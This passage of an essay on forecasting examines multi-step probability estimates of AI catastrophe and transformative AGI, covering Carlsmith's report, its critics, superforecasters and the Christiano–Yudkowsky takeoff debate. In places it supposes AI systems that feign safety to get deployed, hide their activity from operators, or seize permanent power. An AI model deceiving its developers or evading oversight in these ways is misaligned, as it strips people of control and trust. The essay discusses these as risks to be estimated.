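Carlsmith found premise 3 much harder to judge. Making an AI that would never seek power in any situation seemed very difficult to him, especially with machine learning, where developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But an AI only needs to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can partly control those. A dangerous system also has to look good enough for somebody to deploy it. It might do this by pretending to be safe, which Carlsmith considered a fairly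 specific behaviour. The system would have to care about being deployed and have enough to gain from it, and its developers would have to miss the deception even though they were probably looking for it.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and Carlsmith thought some developers would use them. Developers differ widely in caution, and the careless ones would put pressure on the rest. He went no higher than 65 percent for premise 4 because smaller accidents would probably come first as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a loss of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

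Carlsmith put premise 5 at 40 percent because that much damage is still far from the permanent defeat of humanity. On the other hand, people would already have failed to heed several warnings by then. He said he hadn't thought much about premise 6. Losing power would matter less if the AIs went on to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share similar goals, but he didn't want to rely on that.

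The least likely premise here has a probability of 40 percent, so none of them is a miracle by any ordinary standard. The probability of the whole scenario is still below a 10 percent threshold.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that starts when someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system. He also saw two reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and forecasts of that kind are usually wrong. And he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues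 who already worried about AI.

In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This short version doesn't require strong incentives, so its probability should be at least the long version's 5.1 percent, but the gap is small enough to be due to rounding. The similar results are only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to make the two versions agree.

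In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises or explaining the change. In published replies to a reviewer, Nate Soares, he had mentioned one possible reason: AI systems that do $1 trillion of damage might usually be able to go on to take over. He was considering revising premise 5 to reflect that. If he changed only premise 5, it would have to rise from 40 to 78 percent to bring the total to 10 percent.

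The total would also roughly double, to 9.9 percent, if the first two premises became certain and the others did not change. AI companies now compete to sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so both premises seem much more likely to be true than they did in 2021.

### Small changes in the factors

Carlsmith's result is sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities of his premises if those changes all go in the same direction. In this table, premise 6 stays at 95 percent and the other five move together.

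| Change to each of premises 1 to 5 | Product |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points lower | 0.5% |
| 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| No change | 5.1% |
| 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| 20 points higher | 24.7% |

Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 deserves 40 percent or 50. Yet someone who rates each of the five premises 10 points higher than Carlsmith does gets a total more than six times that of someone who rates each 10 points lower. A 10-point change also affects the total more when the premise's probability is low. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising premise 2 from 80 to 90 percent multiplies it by only 1.125.

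Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If premise 3 goes up by 10 points and premise 5 goes down by 10, the total is 4.8 percent, close to the original estimate. So a product of six rough guesses can be quite accurate if the guesses are as likely to be too high as too low, though Yudkowsky believes they are usually too low.

### Silver's six stages

His standard example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent, he put Trump's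 overall chance at 2 percent.

Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to start, makes a more careful criticism based on the later stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Silver may have been right to think Trump's early success unlikely, but he was wrong to assume that, if it happened, Trump would still have no better than an even chance at each later stage.

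Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Trump is a strong candidate who passes any stage nine times out of ten, and an 80 percent chance that he is a weak one who passes four times out of ten. His chance at the first stage is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

which is Silver's figure. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong. Given the earlier successes, his chances at the six stages are about 50, 58, 68, 77, 83 and 87 percent. They multiply to 11 percent, seven times what six coin tosses give. After four successes he has a 72 percent chance of passing the last two stages, close to what the markets said in March.

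Silver knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky's first explanation for the mistake is that people find it hard to change their minds enough about something they have only imagined. A forecaster who imagines in August that Trump wins four times tends to keep his August opinion of Trump's strength as a candidate, though he would revise it if he saw those wins happen.

The second explanation is that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 100 percent. For instance, a market price of 75 percent would fit an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the convention. Without a market to point to, someone who said 90 percent about American politics would have sounded rash, particularly to people who had read the research on overconfidence that Nielsen relied on when he set his ranges.

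Third, forecasters may treat optional stages as required. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to survive the sixth.

Yudkowsky calls the combination of these errors the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any proposition can look improbable if a writer lists enough stages and gives each a middling probability, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. He calls the method "a doomed methodology" and advises giving it up altogether, because if Silver couldn't use it safely, nobody else should try.

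That goes further than the example justifies. In a post quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later said that his early forecasts of Trump's chances hadn't come from a statistical model. Sam Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and thought the data had long pointed clearly towards Trump while Silver "acted like a pundit". So Silver's low estimate came partly from his opinion of Trump, not just from the multiplication. Morris (2016) reports in Fortune that Silver's estimate was still only 12 or 13 percent in early January, long after he published the six stages.

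In his post-mortem, Silver suggested that 10 to 12 percent would have been a better starting figure. That works out to about 69 percent for each of the six stages, if all are equally likely, instead of 50, and 69 percent would not have seemed extreme for any of them.

### Soares's review

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought Carlsmith had made Silver's mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he considers a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving every step a probability near 50 percent. With n steps, the final probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 percent, and Soares worried that the report's figures were mostly a product of its format.

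The match is only suggestive. Any figure between 1.5 and 12.5 percent would have seemed to fit, and Carlsmith didn't put every step near 50 percent. He gave 80 percent to incentives and 95 percent to the last premise, with reasons for each. A better test is whether people who know about the problem still change their answers when the number of steps changes. Soares ran this test on himself by accident. He gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a product of 77 percent. Then he tried the six-premise version and got 69 percent. Part of the drop came from splitting the last premise of the shorter version. He had rated it at 95 percent as a whole, but he rated two of its parts at 95 percent each, which multiply to about 90 percent. He took this as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy himself.

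An effect of that size can't account for the difference between 5 percent and 77, most of which comes from disagreement about AI. Soares expected little middle ground between systems too weak to do much harm and systems able to kill everyone, so he doubted there would be many trillion-dollar accidents that people survived. He also didn't expect people to learn from any that happened. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had produced a strong reaction. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war.

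They also disagreed about whether catastrophe or survival should be treated as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. Carlsmith had restated his case as a list of ways things could turn out well, and found a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this list was disjunctive, since any one item on it is enough, so middling probabilities would push the estimate towards safety. He illustrated this with a conjunctive version, in which survival to 2070 needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would conclude that humanity had a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or people might manage with less time.

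Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right response is to multiply the probabilities. A good argument splits a claim at its natural divisions, and when several premises share a cause, it makes that cause a premise too. In Silver's case, Trump's strength as a campaigner should have been a separate premise. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff or a general failure of governments and companies to respond as possible shared causes. Other premises seemed to him to have little to do with each other, such as how hard alignment is and when the technology arrives.

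This rule is better than avoiding multiplication, but it is harder to follow. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky took years to agree on the shared cause behind their dispute.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report. Twenty-one of them rated the six premises independently in September 2022. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

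| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
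| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole scenario directly, their median was 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. That gap is consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy, but in the first round, in September 2022, the median direct estimate was lower than the product, at 0.3 percent compared with 0.9 percent.

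The comparison is unreliable because the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next, so a product of medians need not match anyone's opinion. The direct estimates weren't fully independent either. About a dozen of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure almost identical to the product of their own six premise estimates, so they had probably multiplied them. A few hadn't, including an AI expert whose premise estimates multiply to 0.4 percent but who gave an overall probability of 15 percent. The numbers don't show which of those two figures to believe.

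The superforecasters also answered a broader question. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 percent. If AGI exists by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity to extinction or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent. This estimate covers another 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's particular path, so a higher figure is unsurprising.

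Carlsmith said he had moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates, because the arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much. He was also unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had a further reason on premise 6, because whether a world run by AIs would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

### Describing more routes

Yudkowsky's complaint about omitted routes suggests an obvious remedy, which is to list them. That has a bias of its own. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions and not of the events behind them. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

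s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. If A can happen in two ways, naming both usually brings more evidence to mind than naming A alone, so the support for A goes up although the event is the same.

In one experiment of this kind, people estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others estimated the parts separately and gave 18 percent to cancer, 22 percent to heart attacks and 33 percent to other natural causes, which adds up to 73 percent. Spelling out the alternative lowers the estimate. With invented numbers, if "AI takes over" has a support of 1 and "AI does not take over" has a support of 9, the judged probability of a takeover is 10 percent. Listing several ways a takeover could happen might raise the 1 to 1.5 and the probability to 14 percent. Listing several ways people might prevent one could raise the 9 to 12 and lower the probability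 to 8 percent.

So a writer can push a reader's estimate up by describing more routes, or down by adding more stages, without teaching the reader anything new about AI. The higher estimate isn't always less accurate, though, because a list may remind people of a real possibility they had overlooked. Someone who wants a fair estimate of AI risk could describe the routes to disaster and the routes to safety in equal detail, which is close to what Soares was asking Carlsmith to do.

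*Support Theory* also reports that the bias is weaker when people judge frequencies, which fits what Tversky and Kahneman found when they asked students about 100 men instead of percentages. Asking about frequencies helps less with AI takeovers, because there is no record of past cases to count.

### Why divide the claim at all

Writing the steps down makes it possible to see where forecasters disagree. Almost all the disagreement between Carlsmith's 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent is about what happens after AI causes $1 trillion of damage. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and they gave about a 10 percent chance to everything up to that damage, compared with his 14. But Carlsmith put the chance that such a disaster would turn into a permanent loss of human power at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5. Premise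 5 is therefore a miracle in their version of the scenario, while his has none. Research into how AI accidents escalate, or how governments react to them, would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

A miracle can also go unnoticed in an estimate that isn't broken into steps. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that took five minutes to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7 percent, citing a series of things that would all have to go right. The biology was the hardest part, because more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of work on vaccines against them has failed. Someone who only asked whether medicine might halve infections by 2040 could easily have missed that difficulty. The 7 percent may still be too low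 if infections could halve without every item on the list going right.

Jeff Kaufman has defended the method from experience. He had multiplied the probabilities of the steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky used the estimate as his other main example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman denies that he was a motivated sceptic. He says he wanted cryonics to work, decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up, and would have signed up if the answer had come out higher. He admits that his first version needed more work. But he argues that people who estimate a large, uncertain thing as a whole have little to go on, and that writing out the steps makes them think about each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to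 go more smoothly than they do.

Two bad examples, Silver's and Kaufman's, can't show how often the method fails, and there is no comparable list of failures by people who guessed the total directly. Carlsmith similarly wrote in his report that a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better, and that an argument with very few premises may hide how many conditions must hold. He thought it might even be worth expanding his six premises into many more to reveal such conditions, but he didn't attempt it.

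## Ten required steps: the forecast against AGI by 2043

Two years after Carlsmith's six-premise estimate, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used ten steps to estimate something different, the probability of transformative AGI by 2043. They put it at 0.4 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and "transformative" sets a much higher standard.

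They wrote the paper for a contest that Open Philanthropy ran to test its views about AI. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Both expected stunning advances within twenty years and thought transformative AGI substantially more likely after 2043.

The contest's definition required AI that could perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour. This excludes an AI that outdoes every living scientist but costs $1,000 an hour, as well as one that does three quarters of all office work for pennies but can't do physical work such as fixing a boiler.

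| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
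| 5. They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Only step 3 is clearly improbable, so the scenario might just pass the one-miracle rule. But multiplying the ten probabilities gives the same result as ten steps at 58 percent each. The steps would have to average 79 percent for the scenario to reach 10 percent overall.

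The last five figures are easy to misread. Step 8 gives a 70 percent chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not a 70 percent chance of peace, and the forecast assumes that most wars would not cause such a delay. The estimate for step 10 starts from a 10 percent chance of a severe depression within twenty years and assumes that about half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay.

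### The lowest factors

Step 2 concerns how long AI takes to learn. If researchers found the right algorithms in 2038, they would have only about five years to train AI for nearly every human job. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game exactly and knows at once who has won. Developers of self-driving cars have neither advantage. Their simulations are imperfect, so they send fleets out to drive millions of miles, and they pay people to label mistakes because real collisions do too much harm to learn from. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" expects many jobs to be slow to learn in the same way. A chief executive learns over years how customers and employees respond, and one of the paper's authors struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor through large-scale trial and error on children.

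Step 3 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, allowing roughly a million operations for each signal at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A good AI chip in 2023 performed about 10^15 operations per second. If renting one cost $2.50 an hour, matching the brain would take 100,000 to 1 million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Reducing the cost to $25 an hour would require a combined 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software.

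They spread their probability over a range of computing requirements for an AGI, from about 10^16 to 10^25 operations per second, rather than assuming it would need exactly as much as a brain. Averaging the results gave 16 percent. They also allowed for chips about a hundred times as cost-effective as those of 2023. At the rental prices above, an AI that needed as much computing as a brain would still cost $2,500 an hour or more on such chips, so most of their successful cases need software that uses far less computing than the brain.

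Step 5 follows from the same estimates. The paper suggested that training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations. A 2023 chip running at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so even the lower figure would require 100 million such chips running for a year, or a million chips that are a hundred times faster. AGI could not help build the factories and power stations needed for its own training, because it would not exist yet. But the paper assumed that weaker AI and the prospect of success would speed up construction, and said that without this assumption its figure would have been much lower than 46 percent.

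### Objections to the definition

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* drew a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Several critics thought the paper's question mattered less than it seemed to. One wrote that people worried about AI should care about when it could take over, which might happen long before it could do every job cheaply. Another preferred to ask when AI would have as much economic effect as a simulated human at a given price. In this critic's view, the tasks AI still did badly would be a poor guide to that, just as the tasks humans do badly are a poor guide to human economic growth.

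The authors replied that they had used the contest's definition, and that they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people or for AI that more than doubled the world economy. They also called AI safety important and neglected.

The reply is fair, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the 0.4 percent estimate. Carlsmith's first premise required only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so a reader can accept every figure in the table above and still give that premise a high probability.

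### Are all ten steps necessary?

The critics' best objection was that some of the listed steps may not be required. Commenters in the forum discussion doubted that AGIs would have to learn faster than humans. Once one AI has learned a skill, its owner can copy it to every other AI, whereas a hospital has to train each new surgeon from the beginning. Language models also already take only months to absorb most of what people have written. Others doubted that step 5 was required, since enough chips might exist by 2043 without a massive expansion of production.

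Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that neither fast learning nor a sufficient supply of chips was certain, so each deserved a factor below one. That answer confuses whether an event is certain with whether it is necessary. An uncertain event belongs in the product only if the conclusion fails without it, and the critics denied that these two events were necessary.

Another problem is that success in one step can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can work with less capable robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five numbers will be above its average by requiring every number to be above its own average. Suppose a project needs 10 units of improvement from five independent sources, each expected to supply 2 and equally likely to supply more or less. The chance that all five supply at least 2 is 1 in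 32, or about 3 percent, but the chance that they supply at least 10 in total is 50 percent, because a large contribution from one source can offset a small one from another.

The authors said they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which are meant to account for connections between steps. They make no difference in this example, because the fifth source still has an even chance of supplying at least 2 even if the first four have all done so. The answer stays at 1 in 32. That is the correct probability that every source reaches its target, but the project doesn't need every source to do so.

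The objection only partly applies to the forecast. Step 3 already combines hardware with software, and the critic withdrew some of his complaint after noticing that. The objection applies more strongly to steps 2, 4 and 5, where learning speed, robots and the supply of chips are separate hurdles.

### Conditional on what?

Other critics accepted the list but thought the authors had not fully imagined the worlds in which the earlier steps had succeeded. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could delay AGI for years. But step 5 supposes that the world has massively expanded chip production, and many of the new factories would presumably be elsewhere. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on where factories were at the time. On depressions, a commenter pointed out that past financial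 crises had barely slowed the growth of AI models, and guessed that one depression in ten would derail AGI, while the authors' figures imply one in two.

The critic who raised Taiwan also questioned why the authors gave the disasters a 62 percent chance of derailing progress. If steps 1 to 5 had only about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2043, then in most worlds where they did happen, they would happen just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. The authors explained that steps 1 to 5 describe a world on course for transformative AGI, and steps 6 to 10 describe the chance that nothing knocks it off course.

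The critic named three events that could put an off-course world on course: an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, scientific breakthroughs from a brilliant but expensive AI, and an economic boom that brings far more money into AI. He gave each a 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one would do so is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. Nearly all worlds start off course by the paper's figures, so his total was also about 14 percent, more than thirty times the paper's estimate.

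His sum is generous because he assumes that the rescued worlds escape the later disasters. If they face the same 62 percent risk, the total is about 6 percent. He also conceded that rescuing a world decades behind schedule would be harder than derailing one barely on schedule. But even at 1 percent each, his three events raise the total to about 3 percent. The authors agreed that they had not allowed for such events and said that allowing for them was very reasonable. This was a large concession, since they had written in the paper that even 3 percent seemed unlikely.

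One commenter also suspected the multiple-stage fallacy. The authors had tried to guard against it by asking in the paper whether their framework was a trick, and they believed they had neither overlooked parallel routes nor used unconditional probabilities. The exchanges over Taiwan and the rescuing events suggest that they had done both to some extent.

### Was the brain a good yardstick?

The sharpest disagreement about a single number was over step 3. The critic who proposed the five-number comparison thought the estimate for the brain was far too high, because computers already matched people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power it implied. On the same scale, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would be comparable to a brain of about a thousand neurons, far fewer than an insect has.

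Self-driving cars offered a cleaner test. If driving uses 1 percent of the brain, the paper's estimate implies that it takes 10^18 to 10^19 operations per second, but the cars' computers performed only about 10^14. By that estimate the cars should have been hopeless at driving, so the authors could hardly treat their slow progress as evidence that learning is hard. The author who replied called this an excellent argument and admitted that his own reasoning had been motivated. Still, he thought a forecaster using the method in 2010, with suitably wide error bars, would have been surprised by the result but not stunned. The cars had needed more than a decade, and they still did badly in heavy snow, in crowded car parks and when a firefighter directed them around a burning vehicle.

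He was willing to cut the estimate of how much computing the brain does by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of step 3. Even raising that probability from 16 to 36 percent would bring the final answer only to 0.9 percent. The other nine factors keep it below 1 percent, so whether they belong in the product matters more than how much computing the brain does.

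Both sides thought the deeper cause of their disagreement was how soon AI would speed up its own development.

### The technical steps in 2026

As of late 2026, the case for step 1 has become much stronger. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most of this came from developing the methods of 2023 further, which supports the commenters who thought suitable algorithms might already exist. But step 1 was meant to require algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing. Nobody has shown that algorithms can do this for physical work or for jobs that people learn slowly through experience.

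Costs have fallen faster than almost anyone writing in 2023 assumed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of doctorate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. At that rate of 13-fold a year, a 100,000-fold reduction in cost takes about four and a half years.

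Epoch AI's measurements don't show that step 3 will be complete by 2028. They track the falling price of a *fixed* level of performance on test questions. Replacing an hour of human work may require a more capable and more expensive model, many more steps of computation, and somebody to check the result. Checking and repair can easily cost more than the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker earns $40 an hour and an AI attempts an hour-long job for $2. The worker spends fifteen minutes checking it, which costs $10, and redoes half of the jobs from scratch, which adds an average of $20. The total is $32. If the AI then becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls by only 6 percent, to about $30.15, whereas a more reliable AI would save far more by reducing the time spent on checking and redoing jobs.

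Two tests from the autumn of 2025 show how much AI performance depends on the form of the work. For *GDPval*, OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had experts compare the AI's work with the professionals' without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the professionals on just under half of the tasks. For the *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gave AI systems whole freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, and the best system completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard a client would accept. Both scores are now old, and today's models are far more capable. But the gap between the scores is a reason not to treat success on well-specified tasks as success at a job.

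On step 2, the record of driverless cars is mixed. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities by 2025. One author had said in the forum discussion that wide use across the United States but little elsewhere by 2030 would fit his forecast, while rapid expansion by then into countries with unfamiliar signs and rules would be strong evidence that he had been too pessimistic. So far Waymo has expanded mostly city by city, which is closer to the first outcome.

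Robots are the least proven of the technical steps. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, mostly for repetitive work in controlled surroundings. By comparison, more than three billion people have jobs. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that better software alone would not close this gap. Plenty of people would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any employers hire them to, so the hardware must be part of the problem. That may be starting to change. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that a remote operator could guide through chores it hadn't learned. If such robots sell widely, the argument will be much weaker, but one product on sale is still far from cheap robots that can do most physical work.

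Step 5 looks more achievable for chips than for power. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so using a million improved chips for one training run no longer sounds far-fetched. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and expected that to more than double by 2030. Whether doubling is enough depends on how efficient the AI is. A billion AI workers that each drew one kilowatt around the clock would use 8,760 terawatt-hours a year, 21 times what all data centres used in 2024. At 50 watts each, they would use about as much as data centres did that year. A large enough gain in efficiency would therefore make step 5 almost unnecessary, which supports the critics' point that some steps can make up for others.

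None of the five derailments has stopped AI development so far. Someone who kept the paper's framework but now gave the technical steps 90, 70, 60, 60 and 70 percent would get about 6 percent overall, fifteen times the original answer. Even that may be too low by the paper's own reasoning. The forecast placed success near the deadline, when any delay would push it past 2043. If success could come in the 2030s, a war or a depression would have to last much longer to prevent it by then.

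### If the model is wrong

All these calculations treat the ten-step framework as the right one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have been careful about every factor and still have chosen a bad list. The way to allow for this is to average over both possibilities. If p is the model's answer, w the chance that the model is wrong, and q the probability of the event in that case, then

P = (1 − w) × p + w × q

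Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the framework is wrong, and that transformative AGI by 2043 would then be 30 percent likely. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4 percent plus 0.1 × 30 percent, or about 3.4 percent. That is more than eight times the framework's estimate of 0.4 percent, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the case in which the framework is wrong. Further work on the ten factors would hardly change the total, since even halving the framework's estimate to 0.2 percent would lower the overall probability only to 3.2 percent.

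The correction can raise the total much more than it can lower it, because the total is already close to zero. If the alternative were that transformative AGI by 2043 is impossible, q would be zero and the total would drop only from 0.4 to 0.36 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent with q at 30 percent, someone would have to be about 98 percent sure that the framework was right. It is difficult to be that sure when its authors accepted a change that could multiply the answer by eight or more.

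The blogger Scott Alexander argued more broadly against tiny probabilities in 2015, after readers told him that the chance of human-level AI within a century was one in a million or less. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and people who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5 percent of the time. Alexander pointed out that anyone who honestly gives such a figure should be able to make a million similar predictions and expect only one mistake. He also described a group of bankers whose model gave their trading strategy a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy failed the next year, when the financial crisis arrived.

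Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claimed much less than that. Their estimate was 0.4 percent, or one chance in 250, and they argued that it came from admitting uncertainty, since they gave no single factor a probability below 16 percent or above 95 percent. That is a good response to critics who called them overconfident about robots or wars, but it doesn't address the possibility that some of the steps they listed are unnecessary.

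Alexander also accepted that some tiny probabilities are justified, such as the chance of winning a lottery, because everybody knows how the draw works. The 2043 forecast has some grounds for a low probability too, because doing "nearly all valuable tasks" at under $25 an hour is a demanding standard. A forecaster could defend a probability well below 0.4 percent that AI will meet it by the end of next year, but nobody can predict two decades of AI progress with a model as reliable as the one for a lottery.

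## Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth trends and sudden jumps

In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that a gradual takeoff needs a miracle, which is what sceptics usually say of a sudden one. He was answering *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had revived some of Hanson's arguments from his takeoff debate with Yudkowsky and added new ones. Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, and the two then argued for several hours in a chat room. The transcript is in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

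Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about the years just before. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky expected output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI ended the world.

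### Competitors and small gains

Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that transformed the world without being able to take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. Many companies will be seeking such profits, so they will already have made the easy improvements, and whoever builds the most capable AI will have rivals close behind.

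Christiano thought a jump from economically minor AI to world-changing AI was improbable because it would mean that all these competitors had missed a chance to make a fortune. He said he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost.

He reasoned similarly about AI that improves AI. When AI overtakes human researchers, its contribution would be about as large as theirs, so progress would be roughly twice as fast as before. Later doublings would come faster and faster, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 example, but the early ones would take months or a year, giving people time to notice.

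### "A specific miracle"

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI always comes before a better one, but denied that it must be nearly as valuable. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. He saw no reason why a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the effect.

An AI's surroundings can also create thresholds. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would change little, because researchers can already design one in a day and most of the delay comes from approval.

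Yudkowsky therefore thought that Christiano's scenario needed several particular things to happen together:

- Somebody builds an AI general enough to double world output in four years, but not general enough to build a far better AI.
- Businesses and regulators let it spread through the economy very quickly.
- Nobody builds a more general AI during those four years.

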